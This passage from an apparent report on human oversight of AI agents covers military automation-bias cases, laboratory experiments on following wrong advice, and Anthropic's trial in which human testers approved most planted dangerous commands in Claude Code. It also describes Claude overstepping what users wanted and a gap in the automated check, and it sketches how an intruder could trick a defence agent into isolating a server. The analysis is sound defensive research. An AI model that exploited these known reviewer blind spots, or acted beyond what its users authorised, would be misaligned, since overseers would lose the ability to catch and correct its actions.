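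The crew's own identification started with a misleading signal. Soon after take-off, a sailor querying the aircraft's transponder saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had pointed the query at the airfield, which military and civilian aircraft shared. The query followed the airliner only if somebody moved it by hand, so it may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

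The captain received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began to report that it was descending, when it was above 13,000 feet and climbing. Three others also thought it was descending, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached that view independently. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first wrong report, the captain decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout.

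Crowe thought the altitude report was probably not decisive, because an attacker could still have struck from that height. His view calls for some caution, since he was defending the captain and his own first public account had been wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had described the airliner as diving and outside its usual air corridor, while the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor.

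It is still unclear why four people believed the airliner was descending. Ding describes one theory, from a later reconstruction by an officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway. The *Vincennes* and another ship had given the airliner different track numbers, and Aegis automatically kept the other ship's number. The *Vincennes*'s number was then reassigned to an American aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have got an accurate reading for the American aircraft, not the airliner. Another theory is that the crew mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

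So the *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion. Nothing in the record suggests that the crew distrusted Aegis, and if either theory is right, they thought they were reporting its data. The data were accurate but hard to use. Crowe recommended that the large shared screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that designers find a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

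### Two services, two ways of using automation

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy used similar technology. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both classify tracks on their own, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless somebody intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material put the responsibility on the crew and warned that the equipment might be faulty.

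The study concludes that the Army had institutionalised a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that both could end in disaster. That seems broadly right, but the comparison can't show which approach is safer, because nobody has a comparable count of how many decisions each service got right. The conditions also differed. Patriot's two errors happened within a few weeks of war, when it was mostly defending against ballistic missiles, and the *Vincennes* error happened in a crowded strait during a gun battle.

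The equipment also differed more than the study suggests. Its own comparison shows that an Aegis crew could separately switch on rules for sending IFF queries, identifying tracks and removing clutter. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence it. Some of what looks like the effect of Army culture may therefore have come from Patriot's more limited controls.

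Distrusting equipment does not always protect friendly aircraft either. The 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF may not be working and advises having more units check the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it tells the crew to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that advice would probably have fired at the Tornado.

### The Gettysburg

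The Navy had a similar accident in the Red Sea around midnight GMT on 21 December 2024. F/A-18s from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* were returning from strikes on the Houthis when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook one for an incoming missile. The cruiser fired two surface-to-air missiles, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jet's crew survived. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reported that the ship also fired at a second F/A-18, narrowly missing it, and targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

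The crew had reason to expect missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an earlier Houthi volley of drones and anti-ship missiles that came sooner than the crew expected and added to the strain on people and equipment.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that people who might have challenged a bad decision did not do so strongly enough. The summary mentions no automated decision to fire.

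Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and the defence news site Militarnyi reports that faults in the friend-or-foe system contributed to the decision to fire. On these findings, automation contributed by giving the crew unreliable identification, but the crew seems to have made the decision to fire.

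### Did the failures begin with the software's buyers?

The Defense Science Board had complained in 2005 that IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, that exercises had already shown the problem, and that nobody had had the will to fix it. Ding argues that such neglect is typical, and that explanations centred on crews miss the decisive errors, which come years earlier, when the military buys the software.

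The military usually bought software through a waterfall process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses and known faults that nobody repairs.

His best evidence comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, pushed unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, sailors had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. After Flight 655, Crowe asked for something very similar.

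No approval step could have caught one Patriot failure, because the system failed to act, so operators had no wrong proposal to reject. In 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

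Ding convincingly explains where many of the faults came from, but the explanation is less convincing as an alternative to Hawley's, because Hawley also traces the 2003 accidents to designers, testers and trainers years earlier, and Ding relies on him as a witness. They disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done. Ding thinks that even experienced Patriot operators had too little time and information to make much difference. The British board thought that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly if they had had a better view of the airspace. Both can be true, because a better view of the airspace depended on equipment the crew did not have.

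The choice of cases also limits the argument. Ding examines three accidents with waterfall software and one success without it, but does not compare accident rates across many systems. The success was the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers repaired within 12 hours when demand overwhelmed it. The same Patriot software also took part in nine correct engagements, so the way the Army bought it can't by itself explain why two others went wrong.

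Someone setting up an approval step should let operators try the agent before the organisation commits to it, and give them a way to send complaints to whoever can change the agent.

### What carries over to cyber operations

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than five. The careful four-minute review in the invented shift would have been too slow for the crew and would have used up most of the captain's time. Both had to decide with the information already in front of them. A cyber operator facing a fast intruder has similarly little time and must do the same, so a log that takes three minutes to find is practically useless.

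The arithmetic of rare errors also applies to cyber defence. Suppose a defence agent examines a million events, of which 90 are real attacks. It catches all 90 and mistakes 20 harmless events for attacks. It judges 99.998 per cent of events correctly, but 20 of the 110 actions it proposes are wrong, the same 18 per cent rate as Patriot's. An operator who hears only the first figure will trust the agent's requests far too much. The useful figure is the error rate among proposed actions, preferably for each kind of action.

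Reliance on a single display may be the closest parallel to cyber operations. In the ransomware mix-up, an agent might report that thousands of files are changing names and that it can find no planned maintenance. If the connection to the maintenance calendar has failed, the missing notice is like the Tornado's missing IFF reply. The operator may take it as confirmation of an attack, though the agent has already used it to reach its conclusion. Two agents that read the same faulty log will also agree with each other, as the two Patriot batteries did. A call to the person who runs the server is better evidence because it does not depend on the agents or their data.

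The analogy is weaker on reversibility. A Patriot operator could in principle abort a missile in flight, but nothing could be undone once the chance to abort had passed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting, which Hawley thought was a judgement made in hindsight. Many cyber actions are reversible, so a team can often act on a suspicion and undo the action if later evidence shows it was a mistake. The air defence cases are a better guide to irreversible cyber actions, and to outages that do a lot of harm even when they are short.

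Cyber actions are also far more numerous. Patriot units made 11 engagements in about 30 days of war, while the invented shift produces 11 requests in under five minutes. Patriot crews had difficulty staying alert through what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Cyber operators have the opposite difficulty because they approve requests constantly, so advice for one job may not suit the other. But the higher volume lets a cyber team measure its agent's error rate within days, whereas the Army could barely estimate Patriot's from two wrong launches in eleven.

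The largest difference from air defence is that a network intruder can shape much more of the evidence. Attackers can do this to some extent in air defence, and Crowe noted that an attacking aircraft might use a civilian air corridor as cover. But no enemy caused the Patriot errors, which came from a broken transponder, loose criteria and radar interference. On a computer network, the intruder chooses file names and programs, and may be able to alter the logs on any machine under their control. If they learn that mass renaming makes the agent isolate a server, they can rename files on the DNS server so that the agent isolates it. The attacker can then trigger at will an error that would happen by accident once in a hundred actions, and an operator whose trust matches the agent's past accuracy will trust it too much during such an attack.

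## What experiments show about following wrong automated advice

The air defence accidents show only the errors that crews missed. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can also count the errors that people catch. Most participants in these experiments were students using simple simulators, and none were defending a network.

### Steady reliability and divided attention

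*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported early evidence of complacency. Across two experiments, forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

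For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

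The participants could monitor the automation, but they did it badly when other work needed their attention and the automation behaved the same way from one minute to the next. Both conditions are normal in a security operations centre, where the person approving requests may also be writing up an incident and answering calls from users. A team that tests its operators in a quiet room with no other work will probably overestimate how often they catch errors.

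### Omission and commission errors in a flight simulator

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges moved into a red zone.

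Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no alert on six of them, so a student who waited for one would make an omission error. It gave a wrong instruction on the other six, so a student who obeyed it would make a commission error.

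Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without an alert, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design.

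However, the students with the aid did better overall. These are their average numbers of correct responses, with the middle row worked out by subtraction:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If every mistake matters equally, the aid helped overall. But the gain was only 1.8 times the loss, so if a mistake on an event the aid got wrong does twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students were better off without it. If the aid had failed on about a fifth of events instead of an eighth, and the students had behaved the same way, it would not have increased their total number of correct responses.

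These calculations are rough, partly because the scoring was lenient. On the six events without an alert, any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. That may help explain why students without the aid scored so much better on those events than on ordinary ones.

Later accounts often give different figures. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, write that Skitka and colleagues found omission errors 55 per cent of the time and commission errors nearly 100 per cent of the time, and that people performed worse with the aid than without it. The averages in the NASA report are 41 and 65 per cent, and overall performance was better with the aid. The higher figures probably come from a separate simulator study of airline pilots by the same research group. The NASA report is also slightly inconsistent, because its discussion gives 65 per cent accuracy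 on the events without an alert, which would mean that students missed 35 per cent of them rather than 41.

The students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. Its alerts and its instructions were each 94 per cent reliable by the report's count, but the students guessed about 82 per cent on average. A manager who surveys operators and finds them suitably sceptical of the agent therefore learns little about what they will approve.

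Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than a belief that caused it.

### Does a second person help?

Skitka then tested some obvious safeguards on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training. One group heard that they could check the aid against the gauges, another that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

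On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events without an alert and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a measurable difference. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error reduced the wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training. Participants who were told that they must verify followed 3.31, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. No safeguard measurably reduced missed events.

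The result for pairs should worry any organisation that plans to add a second approver. The copilots were supposed to help with the monitoring, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so their attention was divided too. A second operator with their own queue is in much the same position. With only 48 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. It also did not test a second person with independent evidence, which the Patriot batteries lacked.

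### When the aid recommends an action

Skitka's aid both reported events and told people how to respond. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman separated these functions in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). In a simulated targeting task, eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions in different forms. The aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

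Participants decided faster with a correct aid than without one. When the aid was 80 per cent reliable, wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more than badly organised information did. When it was 60 per cent reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Wrong recommendations were therefore a particular problem when the aid was usually right, and most organisations would want an agent to be usually right before deploying it.

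Cummings has studied how operators redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argues that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard evidence against it or not look for any, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advises against high levels of automation in time-critical work with many changing constraints, because the aid can't be perfectly reliable there. This advice is hard for a cyber team to follow, because the team most needs automation in situations like a 27-second breakout, when a person is also most likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

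*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked automation by how much of the work it took over, from gathering or analysing information to selecting an action and then carrying it out. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at handling failures and less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

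A plausible reason is that people who receive only organised information have to follow what is happening to reach a decision, while people who receive a proposed action only have to agree to it. If the proposal is wrong, they have to work out the situation from the beginning, usually with little time left. Approval requests always have this disadvantage because the agent has already selected an action.

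Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should derive design principles from observing complex settings instead of from experiments. This is a good reason not to apply the size of any laboratory effect to a real control room, for example by assuming that operators will obey 65 per cent of an agent's wrong requests because Skitka's students did. The direction of the effect is better supported, since some Patriot operators also confirmed wrong targets in a very complex setting.

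### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. An operator with several tasks must divide limited attention among them. The operator gives less attention to automation that seems to be working, because neglecting it usually has no visible effect, unlike neglecting a manual task. The operator then looks less often at the evidence that would reveal a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it.

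Rare errors make the problem worse. In the invented shift, an operator who spends four minutes on each request can review 120 of the 1,200, or a tenth. Each of the twelve wrong actions then has a 90 per cent chance of being somewhere else in the queue, so the chance that this operator sees none of them is

0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent.

Careful checking would find one wrong action per 100 requests on average, and reviewing that many takes six hours and 40 minutes. On more than a quarter of shifts spent this way, even a perfectly careful operator would find nothing wrong. The queue grows during each check, so the operator sees the delay immediately but the benefit perhaps once a day.

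Some of this reduced checking may be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator who checks each display exactly as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how much checking was warranted and show that the person did less, and most of these experiments did not do this. The objection is weaker for Skitka's students, because the researchers had told them which instruments were always right and the correct reading was on the same screen.

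That experiment also suggests that the effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. Looking at a gauge takes about a second, yet the students obeyed most of the wrong instructions. Some may have been too busy following the target to look. Others may have looked and still deferred to the aid, which Jovchevski and colleagues would call the strong form of automation bias. Error counts alone can't separate the two groups.

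Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Teaching people about the errors was useful because it reduced how often they followed wrong instructions by about a third, but they still followed more than two in six.

### Cadets and the public

The students in these simulators had no military training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers chose these 702 from a much larger survey for being 25 or younger and having attended university.

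Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of either 7 or 10 seconds. The pictures were partly obscured, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be hidden completely.

Participants gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time regardless of how they described the adviser.

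To count errors, the researchers used only the rounds with AI advice in which a participant could have checked the answer from the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Share of wrong advice followed, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

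The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds counted, including those with the other kind of advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of their 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent. But only about half of those rounds, or 258, had wrong advice, so cadets followed about 8 per cent of the wrong advice they received. The same calculation for the public gives about 18 per cent.

This explains most of the difference between those rates and the adjusted ones in the last row. The adjusted rates come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, so they have the more natural denominator and are the better ones to compare with a catch rate. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, but these change the rates very little. The adjusted rates correspond to the cadets catching about 92 per cent of wrong advice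 and the public about 82 per cent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. Doubling them in the same way implies that both groups rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The researchers' counting method probably explains this. They defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice. The 516 rounds seem to include such cases, because they are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

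Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, so cadets probably started with the right answer more often and had fewer chances to reject correct advice. If so, the similar percentages don't show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

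The same counting problem affects wrong advice, but less. Some participants probably started with the same wrong answer the AI gave, so they could not switch to it. The share who gave up a correct answer on wrong advice was therefore probably higher than 8 and 18 per cent.

### Did training make the difference?

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice seems real, but the reason is uncertain. A practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice, so part of the gap could reflect skill at the task rather than a better attitude to AI. However, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61 per cent lower after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation.

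The three years between the surveys are a more serious problem. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used an AI chatbot, while the cadets answered in 2025, after two and a half years of people becoming familiar with chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. They concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date. A civilian sample from 2025 would have separated the effect of West Point from that of the intervening years.

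The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, and 72 per cent of them were men, against 43 per cent of the public sample. They were also volunteers, since only 236 of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey. The experiment did not assign anyone to military training, so it can't separate the effect of that training from differences in the kind of person who chooses it.

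One difference does suggest that cadets used advice more carefully than the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical under the two descriptions. The paper treats this as better calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Someone who relied on such descriptions in the same way would overtrust an agent whose supplier had exaggerated its testing.

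The experiment did not test omission errors. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone noticed something the system had missed. The cadets' advantage may not extend to those errors, because the training in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Other experiments give better evidence of under-trust. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a general preference for one's own judgement. If so, replacing the agent with a human adviser would not remove it.

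Seeing mistakes can also put people off algorithms in particular. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

Visible errors may make people more suspicious of everything the system proposes, which would explain both this result and the apparently conflicting 1993 experiment, in which a changeable aid kept people alert. This suspicion leads them to catch more wrong advice but also to refuse more correct advice. In the invented shift, a more suspicious operator might catch three more of the twelve wrong actions but also refuse 5 per cent of the 1,188 correct ones, or about 59. Whether stopping three more wrong actions justifies stopping 59 correct ones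 depends on what the actions were.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding under uncertainty, separates these two effects. One quantity is how well a person can tell right from wrong requests. The other is how much evidence they want before saying no. Warnings and bad experiences mostly change the second. Suppose an agent is right 99 times in 100, so the odds in favour of any request are 99 to 1. An operator should reject a request when

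strength of the evidence against it > odds that it is right × cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval.

The strength of the evidence against a request is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the request were wrong than if it were right. If approving a wrong action and refusing a good one are equally harmful, this ratio must exceed 99 to justify a refusal, so the operator should nearly always agree. If approving a wrong action does 50 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the threshold falls to about 2, and even a slight anomaly justifies a refusal. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on the action as well as the agent.

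Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this approach in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Participants in a simulated combat task decided whether to shoot at targets with the help of an aid that identified some as friendly and marked the rest "unknown". Unknown targets were hostile 67 per cent of the time with one version of the aid and 80 per cent with the other, so participants should have been more willing to shoot at them when using the second version.

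Participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when the researchers told them how reliable the aid was. This is some of the best evidence that an accurate reliability figure improves reliance, rather than just making people more or less willing to agree with the aid. Participants' reliance was related to their trust in the aid, but not directly to their beliefs about its reliability. A reliability figure may therefore need to change how much an operator trusts the agent before it changes what they do. A later section on remedies covers how to present such figures in an approval request.

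There is weaker evidence that general knowledge of AI protects people from following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the full public survey of 9,000 adults, which found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to be overconfident. But in their own regression, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. These results give little reason to expect a course on how language models work to raise a team's catch rate.

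### From an hour to a whole shift

These studies were all much shorter than an eight-hour shift. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Skitka's students flew for just over an hour. People in the 1993 experiment flew for two hours and became complacent after about 20 minutes. None of the studies shows whether an operator's checking keeps declining after the first hour, levels off, or recovers after a break or a mistake.

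Errors were also far more common in the laboratory. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100 and the West Point advice was wrong about half the time, while the agent in the invented shift is wrong once in 100 requests. Researchers have a practical reason to use higher error rates, because at 1 per cent each participant would need to see 1,200 requests to encounter twelve wrong ones, and reviewing that many carefully would take 80 hours.

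Because of this difference, the laboratory results probably overstate how attentive operators would be, since rarer errors give people less reason to keep looking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with steadily accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy itself makes the bias more likely, but that comparison changes steadiness as well as accuracy. A good network-defence agent would be both accurate and steady, since it would be right nearly all the time for weeks in a row.

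Other differences could make professionals do better than the students. They know their network, may have seen the same false alarm before, and have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. But those consequences, which a simulator doesn't reproduce, can bias them toward either refusing or approving. An operator whose colleagues complain about every outage may refuse too many isolations, and one who has just missed an intruder may approve anything that looks like containment. Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, which the next section describes, is closer to the work of approving an agent's actions.

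## How well people review AI agents and security alerts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its manual setting is approve-first, so it asks the developer for permission before most of these actions. Many developers answer dozens of these permission prompts a day, so developers are easier to study in large numbers than security analysts.

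### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

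Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In the invented shift, each operator would reach 50 requests after 40 minutes.

Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action in place of the developer. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in long sessions. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the automated check disagreed, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

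| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed (5 per cent), so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, probably because some commands were harder than others for both to recognise.

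### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because most of the requests are probably sound. The rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − (share wrong × catch rate) − (share correct × false-rejection rate)

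Suppose the operators in the invented shift also approve 97 per cent of requests, and so refuse 36 of the 1,200. At that same approval rate, their catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 36 refused actions were correct, to 100 per cent, if the 36 included all twelve wrong actions and 24 correct ones. A perfect operator would refuse only the twelve wrong actions and approve the other 99 per cent.

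The trial gives a better idea of how much an approval reduces the risk of error. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but suppose they refused 3 per cent, like ordinary users. Operators who refused harmful and harmless commands at the testers' rates would stop between one and two of the twelve wrong actions and about 36 correct ones. A request would have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong before review and a 0.89 per cent chance after approval, so approval would give the organisation almost no extra assurance.

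Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presents for a whole piece of work. This shows that they don't approve everything out of habit, but it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted. Developers seem to watch an agent's direction more closely than its individual commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65 per cent said because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command.

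The 97 per cent figure also excludes prompts that people have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

### How much weight can the trial bear?

Anthropic sells the product and published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so a low human catch rate supported its case. The human result is still fairly hard to distort, because each tester either approved the command or didn't, and Anthropic recorded the decision. The comparison with the automated check deserves more caution, because a plainly dangerous command is easy for the check to catch.

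Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a harder test, in which the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

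The testers had little to lose, because the work and the computers weren't theirs. People may be more careful with their own systems, but that isn't a safe assumption. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did, for six of seven kinds of action.

Each tester saw one planted command, which is enough to estimate the group's average catch rate well. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. But one command per person can't show whether a few testers would catch nearly everything or every tester would catch about one in seven. In the first case an organisation could choose better reviewers, and in the second it would have to change the task.

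The fall from 17 to 5 per cent has a similar weakness. It compares different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, this difference between testers could explain some of the apparent decline. The fall is still consistent with the earlier simulator experiments on complacency.

### From coders to cyber operators

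Coders answer permission prompts in the middle of other work, while reviewing requests may be a cyber operator's main task. Operators also know that an attack is possible and may have to deal with the outage if they approve the wrong request. They should therefore catch a larger share of bad requests than coders do.

However, the errors operators need to catch are often harder to see than the dangerous command in Anthropic's trial, which was visible in the prompt. A request to isolate a server that is only migrating looks exactly like a request to isolate one under attack, and the operator has to find the migration notice somewhere else. An operator could therefore pay much closer attention than the testers did and still approve the request.

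An independently funded experiment shows how much the task can affect how well people review an AI agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action they reviewed.

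Yan's participants had a catch rate more than four times that of the professional testers, but their task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Some of the overreach was debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. If that action is excluded, the group blocked about two thirds of the overreach. The testers' 13.6 per cent is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention, but Yan's figure isn't a realistic target for a long shift in which one action in a hundred is wrong.

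Yan also found that people's sense of control was a poor measure of their actual control. A second group, which wrote standing rules for the assistant, received fewer prompts but let through more overreach than the group that had to approve each action. The two groups rated their control about equally.

Cyber teams therefore shouldn't assume that their operators will catch 13.6 per cent of an agent's mistakes. But in the trial, more than a thousand professionals working under approve-first let most plainly dangerous actions through. A team that wants its own figure has to measure it, for example by planting errors, which a later section covers.

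### What developers believe about their own reviewing

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the trial suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

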